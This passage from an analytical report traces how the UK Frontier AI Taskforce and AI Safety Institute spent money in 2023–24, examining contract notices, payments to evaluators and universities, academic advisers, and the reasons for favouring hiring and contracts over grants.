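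The effect of this priority on academic users depends on how the operators apply it. They could reserve a fixed share of the machine for the Institute. UKRI estimates a thirty-fold increase in the country's capacity, so if that share were a tenth, everyone else would still have at least 27 times what the country had before. A safety group that could previously run only small models would be much better off.

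Alternatively, the operators could put the Institute's jobs at the front of the queue. Academics might lose little time over a year but lose it at a bad moment. For example, a doctoral student who needs 200 chips for the last week before a conference deadline might have to wait while the Institute runs urgent tests on a new model.

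## What contract notices show about payments to outside evaluators

Staff pay can account for less than half of the £100 million, and the amount spent on compute is unknown. Payments to outside organisations are easier to trace because departments have to publish notices for most of their contracts. Sixteen contracts are known from the Taskforce and the first months of the Institute, up to 31 March 2024. They were worth about £4.2 million, and none of the suppliers identified so far is a university.

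### Eleven partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce named its first six partner organisations on 7 September 2023 and three more in October. It added another two on 30 October and put the total at 11.

| Partner | What it is | Announced | Evidence of payment up to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | US non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities | 7 September | None found |
| Center for AI Safety | US non-profit research group | 7 September | None found |
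| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit working on the governance of technology | 7 September | Secondment of two founders, terms unknown |
| RAND | US non-profit research institute | 7 September | None found |
| Redwood Research | US non-profit AI safety laboratory | 7 September | None found |
| Trail of Bits | US cybersecurity company | 7 September | Four contracts |
| Advai | British company that tests AI systems | October | Contract announced, no notice found |
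| Faculty | British AI company | October | Two contracts |
| Gryphon Scientific | US biosecurity consultancy | October | Two contracts |
| Apollo Research | British AI safety organisation | 30 October | None found |
| OpenMined | International non-profit that builds open-source software | 30 October | None found |

No university is on the list. The list is also a poor guide to who received money, because "partnership" has no fixed legal meaning and can refer to a paid contract, a secondment or unpaid cooperation. The Taskforce planned to work "closely" with ARC Evals on risks just beyond the frontier, but only to "engage" with Redwood Research and RAND on the same subject. It wanted the Center for AI Safety to help it reach the wider scientific community before the summit. Any of these arrangements could have involved a fee, but a non-profit whose donors already funded its research might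 have worked unpaid to gain some influence on how a government tests AI models.

The public record on Advai is inconsistent. North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) preserves an October government statement that referred to "new contracts" with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. Notices exist for Gryphon and Faculty, but a search for Advai found none. The contract may have been too small to need a notice, or DSIT may have failed to publish one, so the lack of a notice does not show that Advai went unpaid.

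A search for Apollo Research found nothing either. The evidence is weaker for ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, RAND, Redwood Research and OpenMined. They are not among the known suppliers, but strong evidence that they weren't paid would require a separate search for each. ARC Evals would need more than one search, because it belonged to the Alignment Research Center and was later renamed METR.

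Three of the four companies on the list have contract notices, and none of the other seven partners does. This roughly fits the companies having sold their staff's time while most of the others cooperated on looser terms. It would also fit the Taskforce having paid non-profits through grants, which do not appear among contract notices.

### Sixteen contracts

DSIT published its notices on two government websites. Contracts Finder covers all but small contracts, and Find a Tender covers those above a threshold, which for ministries was then about £140,000 including VAT. Many contracts appear on both sites, so adding up all the notices counts a lot of the money twice.

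The earliest contract found began on 24 July 2023, five weeks after the government appointed Hogarth (Contracts Finder, 2023). Trail of Bits was to spend four weeks developing cybersecurity evaluations for £164,700. DSIT then bought another two weeks for £88,000 and a further six weeks for £406,100, according to Contracts Finder. The three notices have the same description, so this looks like one project that DSIT bought in instalments for a total of £658,800. The weekly price rose from about £41,000 to £68,000, perhaps because Trail of Bits put more people on the work.

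DSIT also signed contracts with Faculty and Gryphon Scientific in September. The Gryphon contract, listed on Contracts Finder at £52,776, was for a study of how language models could speed up progress in the life sciences. The five contracts that began before the summit were worth £1.2 million in total, and all went to announced partners.

None of the contracts found began between late September and the end of 2023. Eleven began in the five weeks from 1 January 2024, after the Institute had replaced the Taskforce. Together they were worth £3.0 million, and most went to suppliers that had not been on the list of partners. The table gives contract values as of 31 March 2024, apparently excluding VAT.

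| Supplier | Contract period | Value | Task | Procedure in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July – 21 August 2023 | £164,700 | Cybersecurity evaluations | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | 4 – 18 September 2023 | £88,000 | Cybersecurity evaluations | Framework call-off |
| Faculty | 5 September – 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September – 30 October 2023 | £406,100 | Cybersecurity evaluations | Notices disagree |
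| Gryphon Scientific | 21 September – 20 November 2023 | £52,776 | Language models in the life sciences | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | 1 January – 1 April 2024 | £255,600 | Evaluation of safeguards | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | 8 January – 28 March 2024 | £66,201 | Forecasts of AI developments and risks | Direct award |
| Faculty | 11 January – 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Research on misuse and safeguards | Direct award |
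| Gryphon Scientific | 15 January – 8 April 2024 | £392,487 | Research for the Institute's programmes | Direct award |
| Signature Science | 15 January – 10 April 2024 | £148,897 | Automated biology tests | Direct award |
| Not identified | 15 January – 28 March 2024 | £23,653 | Biology research | Direct award |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | 16 January – 15 March 2024 | £289,800 | Automated biology tests | Direct award |
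| Prolific Academic | 24 January – 11 March 2024 | £220,000 | Recruitment for a study with human participants | Direct award |
| Gray Swan AI | 29 January – 25 March 2024 | £128,770 | Safeguards and cybersecurity evaluations | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | From 1 February 2024 | £195,434 | Cybersecurity evaluations and advice | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | 5 February – 1 April 2024 | £235,084 | Biology evaluations | Direct award |
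| **Total** | | **£4,209,302** | | |

The contracts total about £4.2 million, which is 4.2% of the £100 million and about 12% of the £35.5 million budget for 2023–24. Adding 20% VAT to every contract would bring the total to £5.1 million. Seven of the contracts, two each with Faculty and Trail of Bits and one each with FutureHouse, Gryphon and Pattern Labs, were originally worth £2.9 million in total.

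The contracts were therefore probably a bigger expense than the researchers' pay, which is realistically estimated at £2.4 million for the year. Even if staff cost £11 million, the most extreme estimate, pay and the known contracts would total about £15 million. That would leave about £20 million of the first year's budget for compute, secure premises and unidentified contracts, or for DSIT to return.

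Six notices on Contracts Finder from early 2024 mention AI research or AI safety but not the Institute, so their contracts are only probably the Institute's. The contracts are with Ginkgo Bioworks, Prolific Academic, Signature Science, Rethink Priorities, Gray Swan AI and Trail of Bits (its fourth), and were worth £1.1 million in total. Their reference numbers are good evidence that they belong in the table. All eleven contracts from 2024 have numbers between 404554 and 404608, although DSIT published the notices over a month, so it very likely prepared the contracts as one batch. The FutureHouse contract, whose notice names the Institute, is number 404587 (Contracts Finder, 2024), and the Prolific contract, whose notice does not, is number 404585 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

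### Who the suppliers were

Faculty had 37% of the total, Trail of Bits 22% and Gryphon Scientific 11%, so three of the original partners accounted for more than two-thirds of the money. Faculty's second contract was the largest of the sixteen. According to Contracts Finder (2024), it covered four pieces of research in three months, on subjects including ways to get round models' safeguards.

At least £2.3 million, more than half of the total, was for suppliers with US addresses. This may be because few organisations anywhere had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities in 2023, and many of those that had were American.

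The suppliers from early 2024 were mostly small or specialised. Ginkgo Bioworks is a biotechnology company in Boston, and Signature Science is a scientific consultancy in Texas. FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, develops AI tools for biologists. Pattern Labs and Gray Swan AI work on the security of AI models. Prolific Academic is a London company that recruits people for online studies, and academics are among its main customers.

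Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did the work most like a university's. It was hired to assess and forecast AI developments, outcomes and risks, which a policy or economics department could also have done. The contract lasted less than three months and was worth £66,201, too little to pay a junior researcher for a year once overheads are included.

No contract in the table ran for much more than three months. A university group could have finished a small testing project in that time if it had people free, but a doctoral project lasts three years or more.

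### How DSIT avoided a competition

Faculty's first contract shows how DSIT could choose a supplier without inviting others to bid. DSIT's Find Tender notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, describes the purchase only as a "link to a unique capability Faculty have". It gives a value of £487,325 and a signing date of 5 September 2023. Price was the only award criterion, but DSIT received one tender, so price can't have affected the choice.

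According to Contracts Finder, DSIT published the notice on 4 October and the contract ended on 3 November, the day after the summit. Faculty was almost halfway through the work when the notice came out, so a university group that saw it that day was too late to offer to do the work itself.

At an illustrative rate of £1,500 per person per day, the sum would have paid for a team of about seven for the whole two months. The Taskforce had about ten researchers of its own when it signed the contract, so this one contract could have added more than half that number.

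DSIT justified awarding the contract directly to Faculty by stating that competition was "absent for technical reasons" and that only Faculty could supply the services. The notice cites regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, the rules for government purchases at the time. The regulation allowed a department to go straight to one supplier if nobody else was technically able to do the work, there was no reasonable alternative, and the department had not ruled out competitors by defining its needs too narrowly.

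The same regulation had a separate ground for extreme urgency, which DSIT did not use. That ground required an emergency that the department could not have foreseen, and the government had itself announced the approaching summit in June.

DSIT also ticked a box stating that the purchase was outside the regulations. The regulations did exempt some research services, mainly those whose benefits a department did not keep to itself, so DSIT may have been right to tick it. But in that case it did not need to show that Faculty was the only possible supplier. The same combination appears in at least seven other notices, so officials probably copied it from one to the next.

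These eight notices cover seven suppliers, and in each notice DSIT stated that only the chosen supplier could do the work. This is fairly plausible for Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the Taskforce, had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, a model for writing computer code. Few people had that experience in 2023, and most of them worked for the companies the Taskforce wanted to check. The claim is harder to accept for Prolific in Find Tender's *Human Uplift Study*, because other companies also recruit participants for online research. Prolific may still have been the only one that met some special requirement.

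The legal ground for the Ginkgo contract is more doubtful. In Find Tender's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024), DSIT stated that only Ginkgo could supply the services. But according to Contracts Finder, Signature Science began work under a contract with almost the same description one day before Ginkgo did. The two contracts may have covered different areas of biology, or DSIT may have wanted two independent sets of tests. But if the tasks were interchangeable, at least two suppliers could do the work, and the legal ground would not have applied.

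Universities could not bid for contracts that DSIT awarded directly unless DSIT approached them first, though this evidence does not show that a university would have won a competition.

### One contract with three descriptions

The table lists two of Trail of Bits' contracts as framework call-offs. A call-off is an order under a framework, which is an agreement that fixes terms with one or more suppliers in advance, usually after a competition. A reader of Contracts Finder alone might therefore conclude that Trail of Bits had competed for a place on a framework before receiving any work.

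Documents for the third contract make this doubtful. Contracts Finder also lists it as a call-off, but Find Tender's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) describes it as a direct award to the only possible supplier. DSIT's *Framework Award Form*, which both sides signed on 14 September, describes it as a "direct award (under framework terms)". The framework in that form ran from 18 September to 30 October, the same dates as the contract. DSIT seems to have filled in a standard framework document for a single purchase.

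If DSIT handled the two earlier contracts in the same way, none of the sixteen was awarded through a known competition. This is uncertain because no award form for those two has been found. Together they were worth £252,700, only 6% of the total.

### Extensions and exchange rates

The Institute extended several of its contracts in the spring of 2024. Find Tender's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) lists Pattern Labs' contract at £195,434. On 8 April DSIT raised it to £293,151, exactly one and a half times the original. Contracts Finder gives both figures in the same entry, so this was an extension and not a second contract. The table uses the lower figure because DSIT made the change after 31 March. With the higher figure, the total would be £4.3 million.

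Rethink Priorities' contract also grew by exactly half, from £44,134 to £66,201, according to Contracts Finder. Gryphon Scientific's second contract grew by the same proportion in dollars when DSIT extended it from eight weeks to twelve. Pattern Labs' extended contract ran for exactly twelve weeks, so it was probably for eight weeks originally. The Institute seems to have been buying research time at a fixed weekly price and adding four weeks when it wanted more.

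Signature Science's contract is an exception. Its value rose by only 8%, from £137,900 to £148,897, so DSIT may have paid for a specific extra task.

Anyone who builds a database from contract notices can also misread the value of Gryphon's contract. Gryphon priced the work in dollars, at $334,523 initially and $501,785 after the extension. In Find Tender's *Variation to "Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety* (2024), DSIT converted the first sum at $1.25 to the pound and the addition at about $1.34. The sterling value of £392,487 is therefore an estimate, and the actual cost depended on the exchange rate when DSIT paid.

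The same notice changed the contract's signing date from 23 January to 8 April 2024, the new end date. This was almost certainly a mistake, because work had been under way since January. A computer program that used the revised signing date would assign the whole contract to the next financial year.

Other signing dates are unreliable too. Contracts Finder gives 1 January 2024, a public holiday, as the award date for five of the contracts, including Faculty's second. Find a Tender often gives the day DSIT published the notice. None of these differences would move a contract past the end of March, but they make it impossible to work out how long DSIT took to agree terms with a supplier.

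One extended contract may be closer to academia than any in the table. BidStats' *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) lists an award of about £161,000 to Turing Innovations in London for security tests of AI models by human experts. Judging by its name, the supplier may be connected to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which several universities helped to found. Even so, the contract is a purchase of testing services, not a research grant. According to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, DSIT first published the contract on Contracts Finder because it was below Find Tender's threshold, then published it again in April 2024 after an extension raised its value. The table leaves the contract out because its original signing date is uncertain. Including it at its full later value would bring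 the total to £4.4 million.

### What the notices leave out

The true total is probably higher than £4.2 million, partly because some notices are very hard to find. DSIT titled the FutureHouse notice on Find a Tender (2024) "235084", which is the contract's value in pounds. It did the same with Faculty's second contract, which Stotles, a commercial service that tracks public contracts, lists as "1054475". On Find a Tender, the notices for Ginkgo and Prolific list the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, which the government had broken up almost a year earlier. A search for notices from DSIT or for the Institute's name would miss them.

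Stotles also lists a £1.1 million notice from about the same time, titled "1100000" and published under the old department's name. It could be another of the Institute's contracts, but it could equally be for energy policy, since officials were still publishing energy contracts under that name. If it was the Institute's, the total in the table would rise by a quarter, to £5.3 million.

The table omits at least one contract, for sets of evaluation tasks, because its date and value are not established. DSIT changed the contract's terms, according to Find Tender's *Amendment to 'Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation* (2024).

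Ministries did not have to publish notices for purchases below £12,000 including VAT, enough to pay an academic for a week or two of advice. The Taskforce could have made many such payments to university staff without their appearing on either website, although a hundred of them at the limit would have cost only £1.2 million.

DSIT may also have withheld some notices on security grounds. However, it named Trail of Bits as the supplier of an assessment whose title refers to national security, which makes it less likely that DSIT kept most of its evaluation contracts secret. This is only weak evidence about any work for the intelligence agencies.

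Neither website would normally show grants or reimbursements of secondees' salaries, which is a bigger gap when working out what universities received. The notices are therefore fairly good evidence that universities were not among the main contracted suppliers, but almost no evidence about whether they were paid in other ways.

The values in the table are the amounts contracted, and some suppliers may have charged less. A supplier that did more work than planned would usually have needed an extension like Gryphon's, which DSIT should have published. The award form for Trail of Bits does not show what the company charged, because DSIT removed the detailed prices before publishing it. Departments publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000, which name the recipients. Comparing these lists with the contracts would show how much of the £4.2 million DSIT paid, and when.

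Suppliers can also pass money on to others. Trail of Bits' award form has "N/A" under key subcontractors, so that contract probably did not support a university indirectly. Similar details are not available for the other fifteen contracts. The names of main suppliers became less informative on 5 April 2024, when DSIT awarded a £4.5 million contract, listed on Contracts Finder, to a "delivery partner" that would help the Institute find outside AI specialists.

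## What records show about money and posts for universities

The only money found so far that went from the Taskforce or the Institute to an academic body before April 2024 is £117,027 for the Alan Turing Institute, which DSIT recorded as consultancy. No research grant to a university has turned up. Several of the Taskforce's senior people came from universities, but their appointment announcements leave out who paid for their time.

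### The Institute's payments in March 2024

DSIT's monthly lists of payments above £25,000 show the recipient, the team that paid and the type of expense. March 2024 is a good month to check because it was the last of the financial year and the Institute had its own label in the list by then. DSIT recorded 15 payments by the Institute that month, totalling £1.6 million.

| Recipient | Payments | Total | Type of expense |
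|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 2 | £680,251 | Research and development |
| Prolific Academic | 2 | £207,547 | Research and development |
| Gryphon Scientific | 2 | £184,483 | Research and development |
| Names withheld | 2 | £140,685 | Research and development |
| Alan Turing Institute | 2 | £117,027 | Consultancy |
| Crystal Peak Security | 1 | £116,666 | Research and development |
| Fuzzy Labs | 3 | £103,500 | Research and development |
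| Signature Science | 1 | £51,871 | Research and development |
| **Total** | **15** | **£1,602,030** | |

Some of this money was probably for work the Taskforce had ordered. On 8 March DSIT paid Gryphon £51,934, close to the £52,776 value of Gryphon's contract from the previous autumn. If the payment was for that contract, DSIT made it more than three months after the contract ended.

The payments to Faculty suggest that the lists are fairly complete. After the two in March, DSIT recorded another of £374,223 in May. The three payments total 75 pence less than £1,054,475, the value Contracts Finder (2024) lists for Faculty's second contract, which is the largest known. Prolific received about £12,000 less than its contract's value.

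The payment list also shows gaps in the contract notices. Fuzzy Labs, a Manchester company that Hogarth had named as a partner in February, is not among the known suppliers in the sixteen contracts. Neither is Crystal Peak Security, at least under that name. A search of contract notices could have missed a university in the same way. But if the Institute had paid a university more than £25,000 in March 2024, the payment list should include it, unless DSIT withheld the name.

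### Consultancy from the Alan Turing Institute

DSIT paid the Alan Turing Institute £70,216.20 on 21 March and £46,810.80 five days later. These are exactly 60% and 40% of the total, so DSIT was probably paying for one piece of work in two stages. The list does not describe the work. The total is about 7% of what the Institute paid out that month and 0.3% of the first year's budget of £35.5 million.

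The payments may have been made under DSIT's contract with Turing Innovations for security tests, but no document found connects them. If they were for something else, and Turing Innovations is part of the Turing Institute, the two arrangements were together worth about £278,000, less than 1% of the first year's budget.

The list's last column gives the Turing Institute's "supplier type" as "Grant", so someone searching for grants could easily misread these payments. The supplier type seems to reflect how DSIT registered a recipient in its payment system, not what a particular payment was for. For example, DSIT was paying SmartestEnergy, also a "Grant" supplier, for a telecoms laboratory's utilities, and the University of York is listed as a "Vendor" even though it was receiving capital grants. The type of expense is a better guide, and for the Turing Institute it is consultancy.

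The Turing Institute is not a university. It could have passed some of the money to universities whose staff did the work, but payment lists show only the first recipient.

### How DSIT's other teams paid universities

DSIT's other teams paid at least £1.9 million directly to eight universities in March 2024, so a general practice of not paying universities directly can't explain why none appears among the Institute's named recipients. York received £1.1 million for telecoms research, and Surrey and Sheffield received more than £200,000 each for similar work. Smaller sums went to Lancaster for cyber security and to the London School of Economics for work on online harms. DSIT's February list includes a single payment of £1.7 million to Surrey for telecoms research, which is more than all the Institute's March payments combined.

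DSIT recorded all these March payments to universities under grant categories, so it could fund a university group and had accounting categories for doing so. None of the Institute's 15 payments is in a grant category. This is fairly strong evidence that the Institute made no grants above £25,000 that month, even to the two recipients whose names DSIT withheld. Officials may have chosen some categories carelessly, though, since the same list records a £459,923 payment to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as catering and hospitality.

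DSIT withheld names much more often in the following months. The Institute made at least 15 payments in April and May 2024, worth £1.9 million in total, and DSIT's lists omit the recipients of 11 of them, worth £1.3 million. All the April payments in DSIT's list are for research and development, and none is a grant. Some were probably for work done before the end of March.

At least one of the recipients whose names were withheld was almost certainly not a university but Rethink Priorities. On 31 May the Institute paid an unnamed supplier £44,134, exactly the original value of its contract with Rethink Priorities. DSIT had already published that contract and the supplier's name, so it does not seem to have withheld names only when the arrangement was secret.

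### Other months and other routes

DSIT's spending records for September 2023 show no payments under the Taskforce's name. DSIT paid York, Surrey, Teesside and King's College London a total of £884,000 that month, all from telecoms funds or other research budgets. But September was too early to be a good test of whether Taskforce money reached universities. Trail of Bits is also missing from the records, although its first contract, valued at £164,700 on Contracts Finder, had ended on 21 August, so DSIT must have paid for it in another month.

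September and March are a small sample. DSIT's collection for 2023, DSIT (2024), contains lists from August to December, and DSIT has also published lists for January and February 2024, so a payment to a university could be in one of the other months. A regular programme of grants would probably appear in a two-month sample, but a single grant paid in December could easily be missed.

Payment lists would also omit any grants that UKRI made with money from the Taskforce. On 1 March 2024 DSIT paid £451 million to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UKRI that funds most computer science. If DSIT had included an extra £2 million for AI safety, nobody could tell from the payment. UKRI's grant records and the government's own grant data could show such an award, but the findings above do not draw on either, so they leave open whether UKRI made any such grants.

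DSIT lists small payment-card purchases separately. It paid the University of Edinburgh £750 by card in November 2023 and City University £595 in January 2024. Each sum is about the price of a short course or a conference ticket. The card lists do not name the team that paid, and nothing connects the payments to the Taskforce.

Universities tend to publicise research money. When the Institute later awarded seed grants of up to £200,000, the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* described a project to be led by the Oxford machine learning researcher Adel Bibi. No similar announcement of a Taskforce grant has turned up. This is weak evidence that the Taskforce made no such grants, because a university might not publicise a small contract or one that the government wanted to keep quiet.

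### The academics who took part

Gal was the most senior academic at the Taskforce in 2023. He led Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group and, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, was a tutorial fellow of that college. He therefore had duties to the university, the college and DSIT. This arrangement lasted, as the AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal* still listed him as a research director after the body took that name in February 2025.

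Oxford would have recovered some or all of the cost of Gal's absence whether DSIT employed him part-time or reimbursed the university for his salary. It is unclear which arrangement DSIT used, how many days he worked for the government, or whether the college received anything for lost teaching. No source found mentions new staff, students or equipment for his research group.

Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director in February 2024 to lead the Institute's work on how AI affects individuals and society. His appointment meant that two of the Institute's three research directors came from Oxford. Hogarth did not say in his announcement whether Summerfield would keep his university post or who would pay him. Summerfield joined less than two months before the end of the financial year, so his appointment cannot have cost much in 2023–24.

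The Taskforce's arrangement with David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, was more limited. In September 2023 the Taskforce expected him to help plan its research before the summit, a role that Computer Weekly described as consultative. The following February Hogarth thanked him for six months' help and announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. The summit was only two months after September, so Krueger must have started earlier or stayed longer than the original plan suggested.

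Krueger led a research group on deep learning and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. His group was an obvious candidate for a grant from an AI safety body. The Taskforce sought his help with its research plans, but these records show no sign that it funded his group. It is also unknown whether the Taskforce paid Cambridge or Krueger himself for his time.

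The record is clearest for Nitarshan Rajkumar, because DSIT employed him. He paused his PhD to join in April 2023, two months before the Taskforce had a chair, so his salary may not have come from the £100 million. Students who pause a PhD normally give up any stipend, so his university probably had no salary to reclaim, but his supervisor lost a researcher, at least temporarily.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, was among the first seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board. The board also included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. The government then asked Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. He convened the report's advisory panel around the end of January 2024, with representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

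The Institute provided the secretariat for Bengio's report, which took up some of its staff's time. It is not known whether Bengio or his university received a fee, but a fee would not have helped British research groups because his own group was in Canada.

### How much the unseen payments could add up to

If DSIT did refund universities for academics' time, the refunds could easily be missing from its payment lists. If an academic costs a university £120,000 a year, including pension contributions, and DSIT takes half of that person's time, a quarterly bill would be £15,000, well below the £25,000 threshold for the lists.

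Even so, such refunds cannot have been large for the academics named by the Taskforce and the Institute. If Gal, Krueger and Summerfield had all worked full-time for the government, at a cost of £150,000 a year each, their time up to the end of March 2024 would have cost £187,500, or about 0.5% of the first year's budget. That counts seven months for Gal, six for Krueger and two for Summerfield. The real figure was probably lower, since Gal kept his job at Oxford and Krueger's role was consultative.

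Other academics may have joined without an announcement. If all 23 people on loan to DSIT at the end of March 2024 had been academics who worked for the Taskforce and the Institute for nine months, at the same annual cost, DSIT would have owed universities £2.6 million, or about 7% of the first year's budget. That assumption is very generous, because it means nobody was on loan to the rest of DSIT. People who joined and left before the end of March could raise the figure somewhat.

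### An adviser is not a research group

A university research group is usually a professor with several doctoral students and junior researchers, plus the equipment they need. When a government department appoints the professor as an adviser, the department gets one person's judgement, and the university at best recovers its costs.

A professor with six doctoral students might spend half of each week in Whitehall for a year. If DSIT refunded £60,000 and the university used it to hire someone to give the professor's lectures, the undergraduates would be taught as before, but the doctoral students would see much less of their supervisor. If the £60,000 were a research grant instead, the professor could hire a research assistant for about a year and still supervise the work.

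An adviser's access to models may not extend to their university research group. AI companies had promised the Taskforce's researchers deep access to their models. Gal could have used this access for his government work, but his students in Oxford would have needed permission or government posts. Some of what he learned at the Taskforce may also have been too sensitive to publish.

A research group can still benefit when its professor takes an advisory post. The professor learns which questions matter to the government and can suggest them to students, some of whom may later find government jobs. These benefits are hard to measure and do not pay salaries in the group.

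A post inside the Taskforce could have made it harder for an academic's own group to get a grant, because appointments came under DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy. If the Taskforce had considered funding Gal's group, he would presumably have had to stay out of the decision, and officials might have worried about how the award would look.

### Acknowledgements in papers and theses

Researchers normally thank their funders at the end of a paper or thesis, so acknowledgements could reveal small grants that are missing from payment lists, but the findings above do not include a search of them. Such a search would have to separate funding from affiliation, because a paper on which Gal listed both Oxford and the Institute would show where he worked, but not that his co-authors had received government money. Evidence from theses would also come late, because a doctoral student who started in October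 2023 would normally finish in 2026 or 2027.

The table below covers April 2023 to March 2024 and leaves out Isambard-AI, which Bristol received from a different budget. An entry is "documented" if a published source directly supports it, "inferred" if it is a likely conclusion from documented facts, and "unknown" if the sources found do not settle it.

| Institution | What it gave | What it received |
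|---|---|---|
| Oxford, through Gal | Some of a research director's time from September 2023 (documented) | Refund for his time (unknown); staff, students or equipment for his group (unknown) |
| Oxford, through Summerfield | A research director's time from February 2024 (documented) | Refund for his time (unknown); support for his research at Oxford (unknown) |
| Cambridge, through Krueger | About six months' help with setting up the research (documented) | Payment for his time (unknown); support for his group (unknown) |
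| Rajkumar's university | A doctoral student who paused his PhD (documented) | No refund, because DSIT employed him directly (inferred) |
| Université de Montréal, through Bengio | An adviser and the chair of the international report (documented) | A fee or refund (unknown) |
| Alan Turing Institute | Consultancy on an unspecified subject (documented) | £117,027 in March 2024 (documented); any share passed on to universities (unknown) |
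| Edinburgh and City | Possibly course or conference places (inferred) | £750 and £595 from DSIT (documented); any link to the Taskforce (unknown) |
| British universities in general | Recruits from academic jobs (documented) | No grants above £25,000 from the Institute in March 2024 (inferred); grants in most other months or through UKRI (unknown) |

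## Why hiring and contracts came before university grants

The records so far suggest that the Taskforce gave universities no research grants, and no public explanation from ministers or Hogarth has turned up. Peers did not ask about grants when Hogarth and Camrose gave evidence in 2023. The government did explain why it wanted its own research team, why the team had to work fast and why the state should carry out some tests. Those were reasons for hiring people and buying services, and it is an inference that they were also reasons against giving grants. The case that DSIT simply left university funding to UKRI also rests mostly on inference.

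### Expertise inside government

Hogarth did not want the government to depend on AI companies "marking their own homework". He gave the Communications and Digital Committee the example of the document OpenAI published about its safety tests of GPT-4. He called it an earnest effort, but nobody in government could properly check it. That required staff who had worked on similar models, and DSIT had one such person in June 2023.

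A grant would have done little about this. If DSIT had funded a three-year project on model safety at Edinburgh that July, the knowledge would have built up in Edinburgh, the first paper might have come out in 2024, and the researchers would have had no duty to brief a minister at a day's notice. The Frontier AI Taskforce described building a research team as its mission, so the money was mainly for hiring researchers.

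Lawrence gave the peers a more theoretical reason to start with a central team, based on "absorptive capacity", management researchers' term for an organisation's ability to take in outside ideas. He said an organisation could place specialists close to everyday work, as Amazon had done when he worked there, or gather them in a central group. A central group takes in deep technical knowledge much faster but struggles to spread it. That was a reasonable compromise for a government that had almost no expertise in frontier AI and wanted some by the autumn.

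The contracts with outside evaluators are the main evidence against this explanation. When Faculty or Trail of Bits finished a job, its staff left with most of their know-how, as university researchers would have. DSIT could specify work that its own researchers could reuse, which it could not easily do with a grant, but it could have offered universities contracts on the same terms.

Hogarth's favourite precedent was Britain's handling of new fertility treatments, which he said had gone well partly because of the "huge amount of capability within academia". Universities could hardly have built that capability without years of research funding. The wish for expertise inside government is a convincing reason for hiring first, but it does not explain why the Taskforce put companies ahead of universities when it paid outsiders.

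### Harding's objection about disciplines

Harding doubted that AI researchers alone could build the guardrails the government wanted. She noted that the advisory board had no ethicist or anyone from civil society. Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry into fertility treatment that Hogarth admired, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding thought the great innovations of modern science happened where disciplines met, and the Taskforce sounded to her like a single-discipline team.

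Hogarth asked for patience, since he was eleven weeks into the job and would announce more board members. He said start-ups had taught him that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing." He mentioned that the board included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who could speak for doctors whose patients had used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves. He also argued that the taskforce was already bringing together AI researchers and national security officials, who had previously worked apart.

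That is a fair defence of a team's first eleven weeks, but it becomes less convincing with time. In late November the Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose whether the new Institute had ethicists working with it, and Camrose did not know. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Institute would need ethicists for its work on harms to society. He named one adviser, Rumman Chowdhury, who had come from the board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

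The House of Lords committee sided with Harding in its 2024 report and urged the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers. In the government's response, Donelan (2024) agreed that the work needed diverse skills. She wrote that the Institute had partnered with ethicists and social researchers, and would appoint more people who understood both the technical and social sides of the work.

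Neither Harding nor the committee asked for Taskforce grants to meet this need, and hiring a philosopher would have partly met it. But their objection makes the lack of university funding harder to defend. The companies on the Taskforce's list could supply security engineers and biologists, while philosophers, lawyers and psychologists who do research mostly work at universities. A few small grants would have involved them cheaply as the Taskforce concentrated on recruiting machine learning specialists.

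### Five months to the summit

Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, 147 days before it opened. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser, said her part of government had spent "so much of the summer" on the summit.

Faculty's first contract fits this timetable closely, and its notice on Contracts Finder links to the summit's web page. A university competition from the same months was much slower. Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a consortium led by the University of Southampton, passes on UKRI money to other researchers. It published the first notice of its call for proposals, *Keystone Projects* (2023), on 1 November, as the summit opened, and expected projects to start the following May.

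| Arrangement | What the time covers | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty's first contract | The whole of the work, 5 September to 3 November 2023 | 59 |
| RAI UK's keystone projects | First notice to planned start of work, 1 November 2023 to 1 May 2024 | 182 |
| UKRI grants for projects that researchers propose | Median time to process an application in 2025–26 | 195 |

The comparison makes the contract look slightly faster than it was, because it leaves out the time DSIT and Faculty spent agreeing terms. Even so, Faculty could have done the whole job three times before a keystone project began.

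The guidance from RAI UK (2023) describes a grant process that took several months. Applicants had about two weeks from the full announcement on 30 November to express interest. RAI UK told the successful applicants on 5 January 2024, and they had until 16 February to submit full proposals. Assessing these and preparing the awards would take another ten or eleven weeks. RAI UK had good reason to be careful because it was distributing £10 million in awards of £2 million to £3.5 million.

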